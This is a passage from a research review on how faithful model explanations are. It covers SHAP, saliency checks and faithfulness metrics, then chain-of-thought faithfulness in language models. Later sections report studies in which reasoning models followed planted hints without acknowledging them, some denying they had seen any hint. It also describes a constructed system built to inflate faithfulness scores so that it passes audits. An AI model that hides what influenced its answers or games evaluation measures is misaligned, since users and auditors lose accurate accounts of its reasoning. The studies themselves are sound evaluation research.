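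The tests used small networks and old datasets, so the exact results may not carry over to current models. But the tests addressed what many users want to know, and the local methods that need less computation sometimes beat the ones with more attractive mathematical properties.

A more direct approach is to change the input and run the model again. For the refused applicant, three runs are enough to test each feature on its own. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough repeated runs can detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided its output does not change too fast. The number of runs needed rises steeply if features have to change together. In their example, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect with over 90% reliability whether small joint changes to ten pixels shift the output by more than 1%.

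### Features that go together

SHAP mixes one person's features with another's, which can produce people who couldn't exist. For example, it might combine an applicant's age of 19 with a baseline customer's 25 years at the bank. The model still returns an output for this combination, even though it wasn't trained on such cases, and SHAP uses that output to calculate the real applicant's feature scores.

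One remedy is conditional SHAP, which fills in the missing features only with values that are plausible given the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two earlier papers showing that this version can give a large score to a feature the model ignores.

Ordinary and conditional SHAP can score the same decision differently. Suppose a model approves everyone with low debt, refuses everyone else, and ignores home ownership. In the data, half of applicants have low debt, and they are exactly the ones who own homes. For someone with high debt and no home, ordinary SHAP gives debt −½ and home ownership 0, but to compute these scores it has to run the model on homeowners with high debt, who never occur in the data. Conditional SHAP doesn't create such applicants, but it gives debt and home ownership −¼ each, because knowing that someone doesn't own a home is enough to predict refusal. If the ignored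 feature were a protected characteristic, an auditor might conclude from its score that the model discriminates by using it. Neither version is simply the right one, since ordinary SHAP tracks what the formula uses and conditional SHAP tracks what the features reveal about its output.

Correlation also makes explanations unstable when a lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, which are often strongly correlated. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points may be equally accurate while one relies more on income and the other on the ratio. A ranking that reflects what each model relies on and allows no ties must then change when the lender retrains, even if nothing else has changed. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

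They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where two features cannot be separated. This is a sensible way to learn which features predict repayment, but a worse way to explain a refusal, because the average may not describe the particular model that refused the applicant. The instability they found concerns rankings of features across whole models and does not show that SHAP misreported any one of them.

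### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. They cared most about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

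Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets: LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions, agreed closely (rank correlation 0.90). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had almost no correlation (0.001).

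Two methods can rank features differently and both be correct. For the model 3a + b with a = 0 and b = 5, the gradients are 3 and 1, so a ranks first. Gradient × input gives 0 and 5, so b ranks first. Both rankings are correct because gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, while gradient × input measures how much each feature contributes compared with a value of zero.

The results on tabular data fit this account. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Bove and colleagues likewise attribute much of the disagreement to the lack of a single definition of a good explanation, and say that LIME and SHAP can differ even if both are faithful. Krishna and colleagues suggest that real errors also contribute, since disagreement tended to be similar or stronger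 for more complex models. Both causes are probably present, and we cannot separate them by measuring disagreement alone.

The way practitioners chose between conflicting explanations is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of explanations that disagreed and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in only 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and 32% were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Matching intuition makes an explanation plausible, but it is no evidence that the explanation is faithful.

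The paper also reports that 86% of responses about everyday work described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That figure appears to come from 14 people, so it is a rough indication at best. The other 14% proposed using a measure of faithfulness, though such measures also disagree with one another.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trained models so that explanation methods would agree more about them. This may make the explanations less confusing for practitioners, but two methods that agree can both be misleading. A model's owner can also make its attributions look harmless when its decisions are not.

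### Do the scores depend on the model at all?

Feature attributions for images are usually heat maps, or saliency maps, that highlight the pixels with the highest scores. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird looks convincing, but a program with no information about the classifier could also produce one.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This gradually erased everything the network had learned, so a map that explained its learning should have changed. Maps from plain gradients did change, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the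 way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any classifier.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training set but did no better than chance on new images. For images of handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

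The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input still looked like the bird after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the signed rankings lost almost all resemblance to the originals as soon as the top layers were randomised. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that later work confirmed that Integrated Gradients passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights.

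The verdict on guided backpropagation has held up less well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had influenced it. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so trained and random networks may both respond to it, and a good method would then produce similar maps for them. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks had to differ. In one, each image showed two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

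Binder and colleagues found two further problems with the test. First, it gives higher scores to maps that change, so a method that outputs pure noise does extremely well. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the network's prediction still won't depend on it, so a faithful map should stay dark there. In their own test, which covered up parts of an image and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients.

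Both replies show that the test is a poor way to rank methods, though neither rejects the original principle that an explanation must depend on the model it explains. A method may fail because the images were too simple or pass because it is noisy. Researchers still use the test as a basic check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the heat maps of a new image classifier changed greatly once its weights were randomized. That result rules out the edge-detector problem for that classifier but doesn't establish that the maps are accurate.

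### Can scores reveal a cue nobody suspected?

A main reason to use attributions is to catch models that rely on spurious cues, which predict the answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. The newsgroup headers were such cues, and a reader could see at once that "Posting" had nothing to do with religion.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested harder cases by planting a cue in X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cue was a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to other images and checked that the model switched to that class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained clean models that switched less than 10% of the time.

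The attribution methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that showed only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On X-rays of hands, the four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for clean models. On the dogs, the scores were 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81, respectively, so the maps barely distinguished the two kinds of model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

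Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible cues, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the clean model a median of 4 and the flawed one a median of 3. People who saw only the predictions gave both a median of 4. The maps may therefore have caused some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the flawed model. Even with a warning, the group that saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3. Only the group with both a warning and a tool that tests for a concept the user names rejected it.

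Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They first criticised the similarity measure because, in their simple test, random noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, against 1.000 for a perfect map. They then trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether the model behind it relied on a planted cue. On models not used in training, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the image, compared with 50% for guessing. It was often right even when the image being explained did not contain the cue.

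Heat maps can therefore contain evidence of a hidden cue, but for each cue, the classifier had learned from 70 models that relied on it and 70 that did not, all correctly labelled. An engineer who doesn't know what the cue is has no such collection. Once she suspects a particular cue, she can test for it without an attribution method by adding the cue to some images and seeing whether the answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to confirm that their models were flawed.

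## How is faithfulness measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Most measures of faithfulness resemble the engineer's test for a suspected cue. They alter the input based on what the explanation names, rerun the model, and score the explanation by the change in output. Because they use only outputs, they would give any explanation the same score for network A as for network B.

### Removing or keeping the named features

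DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They call the words that an explanation picks out a rationale, and they score a rationale R in two ways. If f(x) is the probability that the model gives to its answer on input x:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

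A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed, and low sufficiency, meaning its confidence stays nearly the same when the rationale is the only input. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring words as the rationale and average each measure over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

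Now take a loan applicant with a high income, low debt and a long history with the lender, whom the model approves. If "no" replaces every removed feature, the scores are:

| Features named | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer history | 0 | 0 |
| Income and debt | 0 | 0 |
| Income and customer history | 0 | 1 |
| Income | 1 | 0 |

The explanation "long-standing customer" gets a perfect sufficiency score because customer history alone is enough for approval. It also gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score because the applicant would still qualify on income and debt without that history. Both scores are correct, since customer history was sufficient for approval but not necessary.

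The explanation "high income and long-standing customer" does best on both measures. It gets a perfect score because removing income and customer history together blocks both routes to approval. But it leaves out debt, and it might suggest that long-standing customers need a high income, which they don't.

The two measures also conflict on real text. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention-based and gradient-based explanations on seven datasets. On five of them, gradients did better on comprehensiveness and attention did better on sufficiency. The differences in sufficiency were small (0.009 to 0.015), so some of these reversals may be noise. The measures tended to agree when one method was clearly ahead. For example, LIME beat attention and gradients on both measures on six of the seven datasets.

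### Predicting the effect of a change

People can read feature scores as predictions. If income has a score of 0.3, removing it should lower the output by 0.3. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how wrong such predictions are:

infidelity = E[(Σ φⱼIⱼ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φⱼ is the score of feature j, I is a change subtracted from the input, and E is an average over the changes the evaluator chooses to test. A lower value means a more faithful explanation.

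Which method has the lowest infidelity depends largely on how the input is changed. Yeh and colleagues proved that if the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, plain gradients have the lowest infidelity. If each change sets one feature to zero, the best method is occlusion, which scores a feature by how much the output falls without it. If the changes remove groups of features with certain probabilities, the best method is the Shapley value. (For occlusion and the Shapley value, the scores with the lowest infidelity still have to be multiplied by the input.) Yeh and colleagues present this as a way of unifying the methods, but it also means that someone who prefers SHAP can choose a version of infidelity on which SHAP is bound to do best.

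The approved applicant shows how this happens. Measured against a baseline of three unfavourable answers, the Shapley values are 1/6 for income, 1/6 for debt and 2/3 for customer history. Compare them with an explanation that gives all three features a score of 0:

| Changes tested, all equally likely | Infidelity of the zero scores | Infidelity of the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Remove any one feature | 0 | 1/6 |
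| Remove any one or two features | 1/3 | 1/9 |

Removing any single input leaves this approval unchanged, so scores of zero correctly predict the effect of each removal. But removing customer history together with income or debt leads to a refusal, which the zero scores don't predict.

### Removing features and retraining

Altered inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If a classifier fails on a photograph with patches greyed out, the cause may be that the patches covered pixels it needed, or that its training data contained no such patches.

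Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A network trained on ordinary photographs classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. Networks trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% for networks trained and tested on intact photographs. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

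Their measure, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image, and the average colour replaces the top t%. Five new networks then learn from the altered training images. The score is

ROAR(t) = accuracy of the retrained networks on the altered test images

and a lower accuracy counts in the method's favour. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with those four in last place. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to disappear.

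Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better on photographs than a random choice of pixels. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance.

Retraining tests a new network instead of the one that needed explaining. The model described earlier approves everyone with low debt and ignores home ownership, so an explanation that names debt is correct. But in that population the people with low debt are exactly the homeowners. If debt is removed from the data, a retrained network can use home ownership instead and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would score the correct explanation as worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that redundant features cause this problem, and they recommended removing features in stages to look for a sudden drop in accuracy. *Full-Gradient Representation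 for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue.

Another problem is that ROAR scores depend on the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two "explanations" that contain no information about the bird classifier they are meant to explain. One marks random scattered pixels for removal, and the other marks a random rectangle. With half the image removed, retrained accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for rectangles, which makes the rectangle a much better explanation by ROAR's standard.

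Song and colleagues also blurred the maps of real attribution methods. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than the result for the rectangles, since blurring can also remove noise and make the information already in a map easier to use. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so the shape of the removed regions may explain part of that lead.

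### Planting the answer

Evaluation would be easier if the evaluator knew the model's true reasons. Researchers can arrange this by building data in which only certain features carry the answer, or by planting a cue, as Adebayo and colleagues did with text tags on X-rays. If P is the set of planted features, a simple score is the share of attribution that falls on them:

share = Σ |φⱼ| over the features in P ÷ Σ |φⱼ| over all features

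Testing explanations on planted cues assumes that the model uses those cues, which researchers have to check by changing them and watching the output. It also assumes that a method that works on planted cues will work on natural ones. In early experiments, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, generated images by rules so that they would know the correct saliency maps. This worked only for very simple models, and the results did not reliably predict those for more complex ones.

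Knowing the model completely may not be enough to determine the correct scores. The lender's formula is known exactly, but it doesn't settle how much of an approval to attribute to each input when customer history alone would have secured it, and so would income and debt together.

An easier way to test a measure of faithfulness is to give it deliberately bad explanations. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) describes a check in which the program that writes the explanations receives only one of its usual inputs. A good measure should give the resulting explanations lower scores.

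### One model, three winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a small case in which three measures conflict as sharply as possible. They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the measures rank two explanations in opposite order.

Their model has four yes/no features and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. When only two features are present, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the model does not behave especially strangely. The table compares three explanations. Each explanation's rationale is its top two features, and infidelity is calculated by removing one feature at a time.

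| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. Naming features 2 and 3 ranks higher on sufficiency than naming features 3 and 4, because keeping only 2 and 3 gives a score of 7, while keeping only 3 and 4 gives 6. The order reverses on comprehensiveness, because removing 2 and 3 leaves a score of 5, while removing 3 and 4 leaves only 1. The explanation with a perfect infidelity score ranks last on both of these measures. It gives the exact effect of removing one feature, but the other two measures remove two at a time, and the features interact.

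### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin and colleagues argue that each measure results from three choices, which they combine in one formula, the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with the comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation. The distribution ν fixes which altered inputs to compare with the original. The rule ℓ fixes which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The operation A combines the results into one number. They rewrote eight existing measures in this form, including these four:

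| Measure | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Output falls | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only named features kept | Output stays high | Only one comparison |
| Infidelity | A chosen set of changes | Output changes by the predicted amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features removed | Groups with higher total scores cause larger falls | Correlation |

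The formula doesn't cover ROAR, which changes the model as well as the input. Other kinds of explanation have their own measures. A language model's self-explanations are judged by how much they help someone predict its other answers, and circuits are judged by how much of the network's behaviour they reproduce.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why researchers make different choices. Researchers may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may fill in one shared but incomplete idea in different ways, or they may be measuring the same thing with different amounts of error. Shanklin and colleagues think the second reason explains most of the disagreement. Nobody can check whether an explanation is accurate without knowing what it is supposed to mean, and a list of features doesn't make that clear. For the applicant with all three advantages, "long-standing customer"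 could mean that customer history was enough for the approval, which is true, or that the approval depended on it, which is false.

This seems clearly right for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Better technique would not make the two scores for that applicant agree, because they measure different things.

The wider conclusion is less secure. Shanklin and colleagues argue that because their formula reproduces each measure exactly, the measures must define different quantities and can't be better or worse attempts at one quantity. But a formula can reproduce a bad measure exactly. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high always shows weight plus three kilos, and it is still a bad scale. Similarly, the formula would fit comprehensiveness equally well whether the altered inputs were sensible or absurd. Shanklin and colleagues do accept that the three sources of disagreement can coexist,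 and that a choice such as the replacement value for a removed feature might count either as part of what a measure means or as a source of error.

The formula also covers only measures that use the model's outputs, so it excludes from the start the view that an explanation must match the model's internal process. This makes it less surprising that the remaining measures share one idea of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to output-based measures for feature attributions and rationales.

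### Are some measures just bad instruments?

The strongest evidence that faithfulness scores can rise without the explanations improving comes from Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. A film review looks unusual without its rationale, the words an explanation marks as most important, so they trained a detector to distinguish whole reviews, rationales alone, and reviews with the rationale removed. Whole reviews went to the original model as usual. The system reported complete confidence in the original answer when given only a rationale, and no confidence in it when given a review without its rationale.

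Predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews barely changed, but the comprehensiveness score of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 on the unmodified model.

The comprehensiveness scores are accurate in that the modified system really does respond this way to incomplete reviews, but people who use it on whole reviews have no reason to care. Someone has to build the trick into a system, so it doesn't show that scores for ordinary models are wrong. But a company could use it to pass an audit based on these scores without offering better explanations.

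EVAL-X is a measure designed to avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It uses a separate evaluator trained on texts with random words missing. Hsia and colleagues obtained the best possible EVAL-X scores with rationales that merely encode the answer. For example, a full stop could stand for "positive" and a comma for "negative".

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether the measures are consistent. They took a classifier of small photographs, four attribution methods and an edge detector, and scored the maps by deleting pixels from 10,000 images. For each measure, they calculated how consistently it ranked the methods from image to image:

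α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means the rankings are no more consistent than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of any measure was 0.48, and removing the edge detector, which the measures ranked more consistently than the real methods, lowered it to 0.37.

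Low consistency doesn't prove that a measure is wrong, because one method may really be more faithful for an image of a frog and another for an image of a ship. But it makes a method's average score a poor guide to whether its explanation of a particular image is faithful. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes that reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a measure that always favoured rectangles would be very consistent, but it wouldn't measure faithfulness.

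Two other results from Tomsett and colleagues are harder to excuse. When they deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, gradient × input ranked first if they replaced those pixels with the average colour, but SHAP ranked first if they used random colours. When they deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first, the edge detector was among the best methods, although it uses no information about the classifier. Replacing pixels in a plain area with the average colour removes little, so any map that gives plain areas low scores has an advantage on this measure. They tested only one model and one dataset, and they present the study as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do.

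Measures of faithfulness sometimes disagree because they answer different questions, and sometimes because of measurement error. One way to tell these cases apart is to put the question in ordinary words. "Would this applicant have been approved without the long history?" calls for comprehensiveness, so a different result from sufficiency is no objection. But nobody looking at a heat map of a frog wants to know how the classifier responds when removed pixels are filled with random colours rather than average ones. If that choice changes which explanation method scores best, the difference is measurement error. The same kind of choice can matter for a loan, because the value that replaces a removed feature determines whom the lender compares the applicant with.

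### Plausibility, behaviour and fidelity can move apart

The choice of measure would matter less if a better score on one measure usually came with better scores on the others. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether this happens in explanation-guided learning, in which developers use human-marked evidence to train a model to rely on the right features.

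In one study, researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to recognise the clothing. They also planted a shortcut, which was a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. They then measured three things separately.

- **Plausibility** was the share of attribution that fell on the clothing, where a person would expect it.
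- **Behaviour** was accuracy once the shortcut no longer predicted the class, along with accuracy on images that showed only the clothing or only the shortcut.
- **Fidelity** was how well the attribution scores predicted which pixels affected the network's answer.

For fidelity, they altered pixels step by step, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up:

fidelity = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

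Mᵢ is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i steps from the top, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the same for steps from the bottom, and n is the number of steps. The cubed factor makes early steps count most.

Penalizing some networks during training if their attributions fell outside the clothing raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average but accuracy by at most 1.6. Training other networks on additional images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with a smaller gain in plausibility. These accuracy figures are probably slightly too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each training method by its accuracy on the same test images.

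Fidelity followed neither of the other two. With the 95% background shortcut, training on clothing-only images made the networks more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. With the 95% square, a combination of training methods raised accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations shifted towards the clothing more than the networks did. If a network relies on the corner square, a map that highlights the square can be a highly faithful explanation.

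The drop may also have occurred because training changed how the networks responded to the test itself. The clothing-only images had the average colour as their background, and the fidelity test filled in pixels with the same colour. But a version of the test that added random noise gave similar results, so this is less likely to be the full explanation.

The shortcuts were artificial and the effects varied between networks. But the study is a good reason not to infer that a map is faithful because it looks sensible, or even because the model actually improved.

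### What a careful evaluator should report

An evaluator should first state what the explanation is supposed to mean, because that determines which measure is relevant. A rationale might mean that the named features were enough for the decision, or that the decision depended on them. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the three choices behind a score with a justification drawn from the setting, and they try this on the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

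The report should also specify how the inputs were altered and whether the methods rank the same when the inputs are altered in another reasonable way. Tomsett and colleagues advise using several measures, investigating why scores vary, and looking for ways to trick each measure. An average should therefore come with the spread across individual cases. Random explanations and an edge detector are easy controls to run, and a method that can't beat them shouldn't be called faithful on that measure. If the model's owner would benefit from a good score, the evaluator should also check whether the model handles altered inputs differently from ordinary ones.

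For a single decision, describing what the tests found may be better than reporting a score. The lender's staff could write that customer history alone would have secured this applicant's loan, and that income and debt would have secured it without customer history. Those two statements are more useful than "sufficiency 0, comprehensiveness 0", and anyone with access to the model can check them.

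## How accurate are language models' explanations of their own decisions?

A language model can produce statements like those two about its own decisions, in clear prose and with almost no extra work. Suppose the lender replaces its small network with a language model that reads each application and writes "approve" or "refuse". When the staff ask why it refused someone, they get the reply that the applicant's existing debts are too high. Nobody had to choose a baseline or decide how to remove a feature, but the staff still don't know whether the reply is true.

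### An explanation is more generated text

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It writes explanations the same way. If a model refuses a loan application and is then asked why, it continues the text containing the application, the refusal and the question with words that its training makes likely. Lenders often cite debt in refusal letters, so the model is likely to mention debt whether or not debt affected its decision. People also sometimes give sincere reasons for choices that had other causes.

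A self-explanation may still reflect the real cause of a decision, because the network can draw on values it computed when it read the application. But nothing in the procedure guarantees this, and good prose can make an unfaithful explanation plausible.

Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model generates each word based partly on the words it has already written. An explanation written after the answer can't affect it. But information from the input can also reach the answer through the network's internal values without appearing in the text, so a chain of thought may leave out something that affected the answer.

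### Hints that models used but didn't mention

Researchers can test for such omissions by planting a cause in the prompt, much as they planted text tags on X-rays to test heat maps. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the models' written reasoning did not mention them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which models denied seeing any hint while giving the hinted answer.

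In 2025 Anthropic ran a larger test on models trained to reason at length before answering. It added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

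Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that wrong answer, Young counted it as influenced and had another language model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint:

acknowledgement rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers

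The rate was 69.7% over 10,276 influenced answers. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. The kind of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question include an answer key | 69.9% |
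| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules most often and social pressure least often. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models may mention a cue because it looks suspicious rather than because it influenced them. If so, a model's explanation of a loan decision could omit the influences that mattered most, since those may look ordinary.

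Young's higher rates don't establish that models have become more candid since 2025, because the same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates depend heavily on how responses are judged. A second scoring method gave 82.6% overall for the same responses, and for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, it gave 98.9% instead of 68.3%. Comparisons within a study are safer, and in such a comparison the newer DeepSeek model acknowledged more hints than the older one.

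A customer who sees only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgements. Using a rough keyword search, Young found hints acknowledged in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap, and found the reverse, a hint mentioned in the answer but not in the reasoning, in only 0.5% of cases. Young infers that models suppress the acknowledgement. That seems to me too strong a conclusion to draw from the keyword counts alone, because the prompt asked for one of four options and did not ask what had influenced the choice.

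### What an omission shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything that happened in a network, so it may leave out the hint and still be right about the rest. They gave hints to three small models and found that at least 80% of the affected chains of thought failed the usual test. In one of their other tests, they replaced the failed chains of thought with three dots, and the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and hint. In those cases, the text had contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

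They also asked for many chains of thought per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts and the hint about a professor, the figure for Google's Gemma 3 4B was close to 90%. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt has a probability p of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of k attempts does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 16 independent explanations will mention it. An applicant who gets one letter would then have a 13% chance of learning about the hint. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in attached data or visual marks.

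Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false, but in a hint test the omitted factor is the one that changed the answer. If a model refused a woman's application because of her sex, a letter that discussed only her debt would leave out what she most needed to know.

Hint tests are also limited in practice because they depend on cases where a hint changes the model's answer. Newer models increasingly resist hints, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

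### Does the explanation help anyone predict the model?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from a different principle, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They test this property, called simulatability, in four steps.

1. A model receives a case, such as a description of an employee, and answers a yes/no question about it, such as whether the employee will leave soon. It also explains its answer.
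2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer and the new case, and predicts the first model's answer to the new case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

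If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the simulatability gain is A₁ − A₀. Predictors that already do well have less room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the largest possible gain:

normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3, so the explanations removed a net 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

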